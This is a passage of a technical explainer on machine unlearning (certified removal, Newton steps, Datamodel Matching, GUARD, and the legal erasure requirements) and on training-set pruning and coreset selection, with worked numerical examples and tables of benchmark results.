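and the same with the two models swapped. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the small weight change in the influence formula.) Suppose $\delta=0$ and an attacker thinks it equally likely that a model was retrained or unlearned. If $\epsilon=0.1$, looking at the parameters can raise the attacker's confidence in either answer to 52.5% at most. If $\epsilon=1$, it can reach 73%.

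Exact unlearning is possible for any kind of model if the developer prepares for it. A method called SISA splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, so deleting a record only requires retraining the one model that used it. But this changes the whole training process, and Georgiev and colleagues note that methods that guarantee unlearning in neural networks tend to reduce accuracy, require such changes, or both.

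### Subtracting the forget set in one step

Let $F$ be the forget set and $R$ the retain set. At the lowest point of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero:

$$\sum_{z\in R}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\sum_{z\in F}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0.$$

Without the forget set, only the first sum remains, and it equals minus the second. The model is therefore no longer at the lowest point. Newton's method estimates where the new lowest point lies by dividing the remaining gradient by the curvature and moving against it:

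$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta-H_R^{-1}\sum_{z\in R}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=\hat\theta+H_R^{-1}\sum_{z\in F}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H_R$ is the retain set's Hessian, the sum of the second-derivative matrices of the retained examples.

In the model trained on 2, 3, 4 and 11, each number contributes 1 to the curvature, so removing the 11 leaves $H_R=3$. The gradient on the 11 is −6, so the Newton step is $-6/3=-2$, which moves the prediction from 5 to exactly 3. The influence function gives 3.5 because it divides by the curvature of all four numbers. The Newton step also gives the right answer for groups, as it did for the two 11s.

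The Newton step is exact here, as it is for every least-squares regression, because the loss is quadratic and so has the same curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, the curvature changes with the parameters, so one step only gets close to the retrained model.

### Why a small remainder matters

Somebody who knows the 2, the 3, the 4 and the method of deletion can work out the deleted number $x$ from the prediction of 3.5, even though 3.5 may seem close enough to 3. The original prediction was $(9+x)/4$, and the influence function changes it to $(45+x)/16$. If the result is 3.5, $x$ must be 11.

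*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model in which each record has its own weight, which is zero if the model was never trained on that record. A deletion that leaves the weight tiny but not zero still reveals that the record was in the training data.

Their solution is to hide the remainder in random noise. They add a random term to the training loss of a linear classifier,

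$$\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2+b^\top\theta,$$

where $b$ is a secret random vector and the middle term penalises large parameters. After a Newton step, the gradient over the retain set is small but not quite zero, and this remainder could reveal something about the deleted record. An attacker who doesn't know $b$ can't tell whether the remainder comes from the record or from the noise. The noise has to be large compared with the biggest possible remainder, which makes the classifier less accurate.

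Each deletion uses up part of a fixed budget. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the remainder, add it to the limits from earlier deletions, and retrain from scratch when the total is too high. A general formula for the limit would be useless for many datasets. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, it gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2(n-1)}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\lambda=0.001$, the worst-case limit on the remainder is about 100, although the loss gradient of a single record is never larger than 1. The paper therefore computes a limit from the actual data. In its tests, this limit was several orders of magnitude lower but still far above the true remainder.

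One test used a network trained on public images to turn a million photographs of scenes into lists of numbers, then trained linear classifiers on those lists. Adding noise and a stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the classifiers could then handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. Fewer deletions are possible before retraining when the deleted examples are unusual. In a classifier for handwritten 3s and 8s, deleting the most misshapen digits required the largest updates.

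### Better error bounds need less noise

The amount of noise depends on the proven upper bound on the error, so a loose bound reduces the model's accuracy even if the actual error is tiny. Many earlier bounds are very loose. They contain a factor of $1/\lambda^3$, and the best value of $\lambda$ usually falls as a dataset grows, so the bound can rise with more data while the actual error falls.

Much tighter bounds appeared in December 2025. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, studied logistic regression with $n$ examples, $d$ parameters and normally distributed inputs. When $k$ random examples are removed, the average distance between the Newton step and the retrained parameters is in proportion to

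$$\frac{kd}{n^2},$$

and the average distance between the influence function's estimate and the Newton step is in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{kd}\,(k+d)}{n^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The second distance is $(k+d)/\sqrt{kd}$ times the first. For one deletion from a model with 100 parameters, this is about 10, so the influence function's error is much larger than that of the Newton step. With 100 deletions it is only 2. If an adversary chooses the $k$ examples to make the error as large as possible, the Newton step's error grows in proportion to $k^2+kd$ instead of $kd$.

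These formulas require both $k$ and $d$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, studied models with about as many parameters as examples. For these models, one Newton step was unreliable even for deleting a single record, because the noise needed to hide its error would spoil the predictions. Two steps were enough to delete a small, fixed number of records. The second step recomputes the gradient and curvature at the updated parameters, which corrects most of the first step's error.

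### Where deep networks break the guarantee

Like the influence function, the Newton step assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. For a loss with several low points, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, under certain conditions, a low point lies near the Newton step. But retraining from a new random start could lead to a completely different one. Without a bound on the distance between the Newton step and the retrained models, it is unclear how much noise would hide the difference.

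One way around this is to delete data only from the last layer. If a network learned from public data and only a linear classifier on top of it uses private records, the guarantee for linear models applies. If the network itself needs private data, Guo and colleagues train it with differential privacy, which uses noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model. They tested this on photographs of house numbers with a very strict guarantee ($\epsilon\approx0.1$). Accuracy was 71.2% when they used their deletion method for the last layer, compared with 22.7% when they trained the whole network with differential privacy.

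Most methods for deep networks fine-tune the model and offer no guarantees. Fine-tuning only on the retained examples changes the model little, because it already fits them. Georgiev and colleagues showed this in a linear model with 400 parameters, 100 training examples and 5 examples to delete. Less than 0.01% of the necessary change lay in directions that training on the retained examples could affect.

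Many methods therefore use gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set step by step. This is the Newton step without the Hessian, and it has no natural stopping point. In the four-number model, with a learning rate of 0.1, ascent on the 11 moves the prediction from 5 to 4.4, 3.74, 3.01 and then 2.22, and the steps keep getting larger. Here we know that it should stop near 3, but for a real network we would have to retrain to find the right stopping point. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Different examples also reach their targets at different times, so no single stopping point suits all of them.

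### Testing a deletion

A common way to test unlearning is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. It can detect under-unlearning, where some of the deleted data's effect remains. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) distinguishes under-unlearning from over-unlearning, which damages what the model learned from the data it was meant to keep. Both can happen in the same deletion.

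*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) argues that the membership score of deleted data should match that of a model that never saw the data, rather than be as low as possible. An unusually low score can itself reveal the deletion.

Accuracy on the deleted examples is just as easy to misread. If a developer deletes random photographs of cats, a retrained model will still recognise most of them, because it has seen many other cats. The deleted photographs are simply new examples for the retrained model, like those in a test set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, put this into a formula. For a random forget set with $|F|$ examples, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its accuracy on new data by at least $a$ is at most

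$$2\exp\left(-2|F|a^2\right).$$

For 5,000 deleted images and a difference of 3 percentage points, this is about 0.02%.

In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to delete 5,000 random images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. One of them, SalUn, changes only the parameters most closely connected with those images. The last column averages the differences from a retrained model in accuracy and membership score, so lower is better.

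| Method | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on test images | Difference from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.8% | 100.0% | 94.4% | 0.1 |
| SalUn | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 99.7% | 99.8% | 93.8% | 4.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 20.0% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 64.8 |

Gradient ascent ruined the whole classifier, although the first column alone makes it look like the best method for removing the data.

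Stricter tests check each example separately. U-LiRA trains many models, deletes data from them and records their outputs on deleted examples and on examples never used in training. An attacker then gets one output and guesses whether it came from a deleted example or an unused one. If the deletion worked, the attacker does no better than chance. But a model that answers at random would also pass, because it treats all examples alike.

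Georgiev and colleagues avoid this by comparing the outputs directly with those of retrained models. For each example, they record the margin, which is high when the model clearly prefers the right class, in 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones. Their measure, KLoM, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KLoM}=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of retrained models whose margin falls in range $j$ and $q_j$ is the share of unlearned models. To take a simplified case with only two ranges, suppose 80 of the retrained models classify a deleted photograph correctly, compared with 99 of the unlearned ones. KLoM is then 0.43. It would be 0 if 80 of the unlearned models were right. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile over many examples, so a good average can't hide a poor result for one example in ten.

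This test needs far more computing than the deletion is supposed to save, so it is a way to judge a method in advance on small models. A hospital couldn't use it to check the deletion of one patient's record.

By this measure, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that gradient ascent usually either changed a CIFAR-10 classifier very little or broke it. When the forget set was only 10 random images, some runs looked successful, but only with a learning rate and stopping time that one can't identify without the retrained models. When the forget set was the most influential images, no run made any progress. They also proved for a simple logistic regression that combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can move the model away from the retrained one from the start, in which case doing nothing would be better.

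### Datamodel Matching

Georgiev and colleagues found a way to supply the missing targets. Datamodel Matching predicts what the retrained model would output and trains the existing model to give the same outputs:

1. Before any deletion request, estimate datamodels, the regressions that predict a model's output on an example from the training examples it used. This gives a coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ for the effect of training example $i$ on the output for $x$.
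2. When a request arrives, collect the whole forget set and a small random sample of the retain set.
3. For each collected example, take the current model's output and subtract the coefficients of the examples to be deleted:

$$h(x)=f_x(\hat\theta)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x).$$

4. Fine-tune the current model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and these targets.

For instance, suppose the model's output for the correct class of a photograph is 4.0, and the three images to delete have coefficients of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1. The coefficients sum to 1.0, so the target is 3.0. Fine-tuning stops changing this output once it reaches 3.0, whereas gradient ascent would keep lowering it.

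Georgiev and colleagues first tested the fine-tuning with the true outputs of retrained models as targets. It took less than 5% of the computing needed for full retraining. Training a new model from scratch took more than 60% to match the retrained models equally well on the forget set. A sample of about 4% of the retain set was enough to steer the rest of the model's behaviour.

Predicted targets worked nearly as well as true ones. On CIFAR-10 and a 17-class set of animal photographs, Datamodel Matching's KLoM scores were close to those of full retraining and much better than those of earlier methods, which often scored worse than leaving the model unchanged. The largest remaining errors were on some of the retained examples. Georgiev and colleagues suspect these errors arise because fine-tuning undoes some of the overfitting from the original training.

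They also tried using only each deleted example's effect on itself, its self-influence. This worked well enough when the deleted examples were chosen at random, but not when they were related, because related examples also affect the model's outputs on each other. Real deletion requests often involve related examples, such as all the photographs of one person.

The 5% figure excludes the computing needed to build the datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues tried estimates based on 1,000 to 40,000 trained models. If the estimates require 10,000 models, each takes as much computing as retraining the original model, and every request saves 95% of a retraining run, the method saves computing overall only after more than 10,000 requests. By then the model may have changed so much that the datamodels no longer fit it. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests. Replacing the datamodels with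 TRAK reduced the computing needed for the estimates by a factor of 1,000. The results were worse, but still clearly better than those of earlier methods. Even the attribution methods that need the least computing use about as much as training the original model once.

The hospital could also skip the fine-tuning and correct each output when a user requests it. But it would then have to keep the original model, including whatever that model learned from the deleted records, and estimate a new datamodel for every new input.

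Later researchers have also used the KLoM test. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues did so, and they mention doubts about how much computing the deletion method takes in total. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied the test to a larger network and 100 classes of images. It found that gradient ascent came closer to retraining with an optimiser designed to find flatter low points of the loss. The deletion method is harder to extend to language models, because they have tens of thousands of possible next tokens and predicting an output for each would take far too much computing.

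### Changing the images instead of the parameters

Wu and colleagues tested another way to use an influence estimate to delete data. They estimated how removing 5,000 random images would change the model's parameters, then looked for tiny pixel changes to training images that would move the parameters the same way during a short fine-tuning run. They found these pixel changes with Deep Perturbation Learning, a method other researchers had developed to improve ordinary training.

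The original program calculated its changes on randomly cropped and flipped images but applied them to the unaltered ones, so many changes landed on the wrong pixels. Its changes to the labels were so small that rounding erased them. Wu and colleagues fixed the image error before running the final comparison.

The method still failed in all three runs, each with a different random starting model and forget set. In the first run, even the best version, picked after seeing the results, classified 100% of the deleted images correctly, while the retrained model classified 94.6% correctly. That version's average difference from retraining was 4.4, compared with 1.7 for SalUn. Stronger pixel changes separated deleted images from retained ones but also made the classifier considerably worse on test images.

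A likely reason is that the method can move the parameters only in directions that small pixel changes can produce, and these may not include the direction of the deletion. Even a good match for one training step is a poor guide to the outputs after many steps. The study covers only random deletions and didn't test Newton steps or Datamodel Matching, so it is evidence only against this use of influence estimates.

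### GUARD for language models

With language models, the main worry is often that unlearning destroys too much. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, use gradient similarity to limit the damage. They multiply the gradient of each example in the forget set by the average gradient of the retain set:

$$a_i=\bar g_R^{\,\top}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

If $a_i$ is high, raising the loss on example $i$ also raises the loss on the retain set. GUARD therefore gives the example a lower weight during unlearning:

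$$\omega_i=|F|\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in F}e^{-a_j/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. At the usual value of 0.03, two examples with scores of 0.03 and 0 get weights of 0.54 and 1.46. Any method that trains on the forget set can use these weights.

Niu and colleagues tested GUARD on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the whole set and then tried to remove 10% of it. The table shows how much of the correct answers' wording the model reproduced. NPO treats the answers to be deleted as responses the model should avoid, and RMU pushes the model's activations for those answers towards a random target.

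| Method | Questions to keep | Questions to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent with GUARD | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| NPO | 78.5 | 35.2 |
| NPO with GUARD | 89.3 | 33.8 |
| RMU | 84.5 | 33.5 |

GUARD clearly helped both methods keep knowledge, though gradient ascent remained unusable. The weights still worked well when Niu and colleagues computed them from only a fifth of the retain set. The authors described in TOFU are fictional, so a retrained model wouldn't know the facts about them. It would still get some words right by writing ordinary sentences, so a score near zero isn't the goal here either.

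GUARD did less well on privacy. On MUSE, a second benchmark with news articles and books, its score for membership inference was 13.7 points worse than the best method's, and only scores between −5 and 5 count as successful deletion. The weights could contribute, since they weaken the deletion of records that resemble the retained data. This makes sense for protecting the model's abilities, but people with typical records have the same claim to deletion as anyone else.

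### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data. The article doesn't mention trained models. Whether the right extends to a model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data, and regulators have given different answers.

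Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data. On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter position in December 2024. Its opinion treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract such data from it, which authorities must judge case by case. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase the data or, in some cases, the whole model. The opinion mentions unlearning as an option for developers to assess, but it sets no technical threshold, such as a value for $\epsilon$ or KLoM.

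The French authority, the CNIL, was more flexible in its 2025 guidance, accepting that retraining can be disproportionate and that filters on a model's outputs may be an alternative. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete whole models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo app, required the company to delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' pictures.

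Meeting either the legal or the technical standard therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the other. An output filter might satisfy a regulator without changing the model's parameters, while a model that meets the strictest definition of unlearning might still reveal what the person wanted erased.

### Low scores and near-copies

An influence score close to zero is not enough reason to ignore a deletion request, because the score measures a record's effect only on the quantity somebody chose. Suppose the four-number data also contain a 5. The model predicts 5 with or without it, so the record's score is zero for every reference value. But if the model also reports the variance of the data, removing the 5 raises the variance from 10 to 12.5. Similarly, a patient's record may have no effect on a model's average loss and still allow the model to complete the patient's phone number when somebody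 types the first few digits.

Copies can also make a score zero, as with the two documents that contain the same fact. Even perfect unlearning doesn't help here, because it only has to match a model trained on the retain set, which still includes the other copy. Georgiev and colleagues point out that the loss on a deleted example may hardly rise after retraining if similar examples remain. If a patient's address appears in a hospital record, a discharge letter and an insurance form, the model can still learn it from the other two after the effect of the record is deleted. The hospital has to find all three documents before it computes any update, and searching for the patient's name and address works better for this than ranking documents by influence.

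## Which examples can a training set do without?

A hospital that deletes a record wants its model to change. Somebody who prunes a training set wants a model that is as good as before but takes less training. Among all subsets $S$ of a dataset $D$ with $k$ examples, the task is to find the one that gives the best model:

$$\max_{S\subseteq D,\ |S|=k} V(S),$$

where $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on $S$, such as its accuracy on new images. The result is a coreset. Nobody can try all the subsets, since the number of ways to keep half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has about 15,000 digits. Most methods therefore give every example a score and keep the $k$ highest.

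However, a ranking can't always produce the best set. In the four-number model, the 4 is the best number to keep if we can keep only one. If we can keep three, the 4 is the best one to drop, because the 2, 3 and 11 predict 5.33, which is the closest any three of the numbers come to the full set's 5. A ranking that puts the 4 first would also keep it in a selection of three, so no ranking gives both answers.

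### Scores from early in training

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for examples that can't matter much. In one step of training, the effect of an example $z$ on the loss for another example is roughly TracIn's dot product of the two gradients. This can't exceed the product of their lengths, so an example with a short gradient has little effect on anything. The GraNd score is the average length of that gradient after $t$ steps,

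$$\mathrm{GraNd}(z)=\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\rVert,$$

where the average is over networks with different random starts. Its square is close to self-influence without the Hessian. A simpler score, EL2N, needs no gradients:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(z)=\mathbb E\,\lVert p(x,\theta_t)-y\rVert.$$

Here $p$ lists the network's probabilities for the classes, and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With three classes, an image labelled as the first class scores 0.12 if the network's probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.21 if they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

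Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N scores over ten networks, each trained for a few epochs (passes through the training data). Training on the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 gave slightly better accuracy than training on all of it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dropping a quarter of the images lowered accuracy by about 1% at most.

The original paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training, which would have meant it needed very little compute. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, traced this result to a software bug that loaded the latest saved network instead of the one from step 0, so the scores came from a trained network. Scores from untrained networks mostly reflected the size of the pixel values and did no better than random choice. The result for EL2N after 20 epochs did reproduce, and Paul and colleagues corrected their paper.

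They also found that the examples with the very highest scores aren't the best ones to keep. When they kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the top-scoring images. When they gave 10% of the images random labels, the best selection left out more. Some top-scoring images are mislabelled, and others are rare but correct, so one needs a validation set to decide how many to skip.

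### Hard examples or easy ones

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed that the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is. They studied a perceptron, a very simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum:

1. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels random inputs.
2. A second perceptron trains briefly on these examples. Its margin on an example is $m=y\,(J\cdot x)$, where $J$ contains its weights, $x$ the inputs and $y$ the label, which is 1 or −1. A large margin means the example is easy.
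3. One keeps a share of the examples, either the hardest or the easiest.
4. A new perceptron trains on this share, and one counts how often it disagrees with the teacher.

Keeping the hard examples worked much better than random choice when there were many examples per weight, but worse when there were few. In that case, keeping the easy ones was best. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between the classes lies, while hard ones give its exact position, which is of little use to a model that hasn't learned the rough position. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they pruned CIFAR-10 with EL2N. They suspect that earlier researchers missed it by starting with large datasets.

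In this model, the error with randomly chosen data falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many examples. Starting with more data and pruning it more severely can make the error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. If the share kept is fixed, such as the hardest half, this advantage doesn't last. Image classifiers trained on pruned data also improved faster than the usual power law predicts, but this requires a score that ranks the examples well. Sorscher and colleagues tested ten scores on ImageNet, and most did poorly. The best needed a lot of computing and a label for every image, although a new score that needed no labels did nearly as well.

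### Why random choice often wins

Also in 2022, Guo, Zhao and Bai compared 12 selection methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in a benchmark called DeepCore. They concluded that random selection was still a strong baseline. It is particularly hard to beat when only a small share of the data is kept.

Their code contained errors, though. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) fixed nine, including one that affected Herding, a method from 2009. Herding adds images one at a time so that the average representation of the chosen images stays close to the average for the whole class. The code instead picked the worst match each time. Correcting this raised the accuracy of models trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 72.2%.

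Random choice remained hard to beat with the corrected code. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10. A network trained on all the images gets 95.4%, and guessing would get 10%.

| How the images were chosen | 5% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest EL2N after 1 epoch | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Highest EL2N after 10 epochs | 25.1% | 38.2% |
| Highest EL2N after 20 epochs | 32.1% | 46.4% |
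| At random, equally from each class | 60.7% | 72.7% |
| At random | 62.0% | 72.8% |

Liu and Han also compared six scoring methods with random choice on ImageNet, on Tiny ImageNet (100,000 small images in 200 classes) and on a set of bird photographs. They kept 10%, 30% or 70% of the images. The scoring method did worse than random choice in 34 of the 54 comparisons and beat it by more than one percentage point in only 9. The ranking of methods depended on the share kept. Herding was 3.9 points better than random choice with 10% of Tiny ImageNet, but no better with 30% of ImageNet. When at least half the data remained, most methods gave similar results, and the best was often Forgetting, which keeps the images that a network repeatedly learns and then gets wrong again.

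To see what went wrong when only a small share of the data was kept, Liu and Han used a separate network's representations to measure how far each chosen ImageNet image lay from the centre of its class. The typical image chosen by EL2N was farther from the centre than 78% of its class, and 48% of the chosen images were in the outermost fifth. A network trained on them therefore sees many unusual images of dogs, for example, but few ordinary ones. Paul and colleagues had similarly suspected that severe pruning by score can leave out an entire common type of image.

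Ranking has two other weaknesses. Two near-identical images get nearly the same score, so a ranking tends to keep both or neither. Mislabeled images also score high, and they can make up a large part of the selection when only 5% of the images are kept.

### Covering the whole range

One remedy is to choose examples from the whole range of scores. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) discards some of the hardest examples, divides the range of scores into strata, and picks examples at random within each stratum. Suppose 900 easy examples have low scores, 90 have medium scores and 10 hard ones have high scores, and we want to keep 30. If we keep the highest-scoring examples, we get all 10 hard ones, 20 medium ones and no easy ones. If we choose at random, we get about 27 easy ones and 3 medium ones. Taking 10 from each stratum includes the rare cases without losing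 the common ones. With 10% of CIFAR-10, models trained on the method's selection were 7.04 points more accurate than models trained on a random selection.

*A Coreset Selection Framework with Ensemble Aggregation for Image Classification* (2026) found that a similar method, which also balances the classes, was usually the best or close to the best of those it tested. But good coverage can't make up for all the missing data. With 20% of CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 53.1%.

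Another remedy is to score the set as a whole and reward diversity. The graph-cut method, for example, looks for the set that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in D}\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)-\lambda\sum_{i,j\in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of two examples. The first term rewards chosen examples that resemble the rest of the data, and the second penalises those that resemble each other. The method adds one example at a time, always the one that raises the total most. Once it has chosen an image, a near-copy adds less than it otherwise would.

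Too much diversity is also a problem. The k-center method always adds the image farthest from those already selected, so it picks outliers. In Liu and Han's measurements, the typical image it selected was as far from the class centre as the typical image selected by EL2N. On Tiny ImageNet, both k-center and graph cut did worse on average than random choice. Herding did best, probably because its selection reflects how common each kind of image is.

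*SubZeroCore* (2025) selects images by combining coverage with density (how many similar images surround each one), without training a network. When most of ImageNet was removed, it did about as well as Forgetting or slightly better. Forgetting reached 55.3% accuracy with a tenth of the images and 65.1% with half, compared with 69.5% for the full set.

### Effects that cancel out

Influence functions offer a different way to judge a set. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Pruning*, estimate how removing each example would shift the parameters, then look for a group of $m$ examples whose shifts cancel:

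$$\min_{|F|=m}\Bigl\lVert\sum_{z\in F}\tfrac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\Bigr\rVert.$$

In the four-number model, removing the 11 has an estimated effect of −1.5 on the prediction, and removing the 2 has an estimated effect of +0.75. Removing both shifts the prediction by an estimated −0.75, which is no larger than the shift from removing the 3 and the 4, but a ranking by individual effects would never remove the 11 first.

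If the loss is close to a straight line over the distance the parameters move, the change in the expected loss on new data, $\mathcal L$, has a bound:

$$\left|\mathcal L(\hat\theta_{-F})-\mathcal L(\hat\theta)\right|\lesssim\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(\hat\theta)\rVert\,\Bigl\lVert\sum_{z\in F}\tfrac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\Bigr\rVert.$$

This limits the loss rather than the drop in accuracy, and it assumes that the training loss curves upwards in every direction. It also can't hold for large removals. The estimated effects of removing each of the four numbers add up to zero, as they always do at the minimum of the training loss, so the formula predicts that removing all the data would change nothing.

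The method still worked well in practice. Yang and colleagues computed the shifts only for the last layer and searched for a good group by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and, as it runs, accepts fewer of those that make the result worse. Removing 40% of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and nearly halved the training time. The method did better than random choice, EL2N and a ranking by individual influence, especially when removing a lot of data.

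They also used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, chosen with their method, to compare 720 network designs. The designs picked this way reached 85.7% accuracy on average after training on the full dataset, compared with 79.4% for designs picked using random images and 85.9% for designs picked using all the images.

### What Data Shapley can't tell

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* argues that Data Shapley, which averages an example's contribution over subsets of all sizes, can do no better than random choice at selecting data unless one assumes something about how performance depends on the set. Suppose three suppliers offer data, and the test covers three equally common kinds of image. In one case, each supplier has a different kind. In the other, suppliers 1 and 2 have the same two kinds and supplier 3 has the third.

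| Data used for training | Performance if all three differ | Performance if 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Supplier 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Suppliers 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Suppliers 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every supplier has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. In the second case, a buyer who can afford two suppliers should choose supplier 3 and one of the others, but the values don't show this.

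The paper proves that the problem is general. For any list of Shapley values and any two different sets of examples, there is a performance function with exactly those values under which the first set is better, and another under which the second is better. A dataset has far more subsets than examples, so the values leave out nearly all the information about which sets work well. Suppose a rule uses only the values to decide which of two sets is better. Its worst-case success rate when the first set is at least as good, plus its worst-case success rate when the second is better, can't exceed 1, and tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1. The same argument applies to leave-one-out effects.

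The theorem covers every conceivable performance function, though, including many that no real training process would produce. Data Shapley is optimal if the performance has the form

$$V(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr),$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. It is also optimal for removing bad data if replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts the model and one keeps exactly as many examples as are clean.

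Experiments with logistic regression fit this theory. The paper compares each selection with 50,000 random sets of the same size. On clean data, the sets with the highest Shapley values were only slightly better than the average random set, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, they matched or beat the best of the random sets. The comparison slightly favours Data Shapley, because the paper used the same validation set to calculate the values and test the models.

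Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley values but combine them differently. A single value hides what an example is good for, so the highest-scoring examples may be copies or all come from one class. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate value $\phi_i(v)$ for each validation example $v$. This takes almost no extra computing, because the usual value is just the average of these. It then builds the set one example at a time to maximise

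$$-\sum_v\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(v)\Bigr).$$

Because of the exponential, repeated help for the same validation example adds less and less to the score. Suppose two copies of an image each have a value of 1 for one validation example and 0 for another, while a third image has values of 0 and 0.8. The average values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so ordinary Data Shapley keeps both copies. With $\lambda=1$, NASH first picks one copy, for a score of −1.37. Adding the other copy would raise the score to −1.14, but adding the third image would raise it to −0.82, so NASH picks the third image next.

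Tian and colleagues tested NASH with logistic regression on small tabular datasets and with language models of up to 7 billion parameters on text classification. It beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size, with or without added label errors. However, they measured success by validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to raise, and the datasets were far smaller than ImageNet.

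### Diff-In on ImageNet and image-text pairs

Diff-In, one of the best methods for finding wrong labels, adds up the estimated effects of leaving out an example over the training run. It needs products of a Hessian and a gradient, which Tan and colleagues get by moving the parameters slightly along the gradient $g$ and seeing how the loss gradient changes:

$$Hg\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon g)-\nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

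Diff-In doesn't require the loss to have a single lowest point. Its worst-case error grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, whereas the error bound for SGD-influence grows exponentially.

To choose a coreset, Tan and colleagues trained a model on all the data, scored each example by its effect on the loss over the whole training set, and kept the examples that helped most. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after retraining. Training on all the images gives 76.4%. Moderate keeps images whose distance from the class centre is close to the median.

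| Method | 20% kept | 30% kept | 50% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.6% | 65.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| Influence functions | 25.6% | 30.5% | 49.9% | 68.1% |
| EK-FAC | 25.9% | 31.9% | 51.6% | 69.1% |
| TracIn | 61.3% | 64.4% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Moderate | 61.1% | 67.8% | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| Diff-In | 61.7% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 75.5% |

Diff-In beats random choice by 2 to 3 points when at least 30% of the images remain, but with 20% the two are level. Moderate does nearly as well without estimating influence. With 20% of CIFAR-100, Diff-In reached 52.0% and random choice reached 50.2%. With 20% of Tiny ImageNet, they reached 26.6% and 24.0%.

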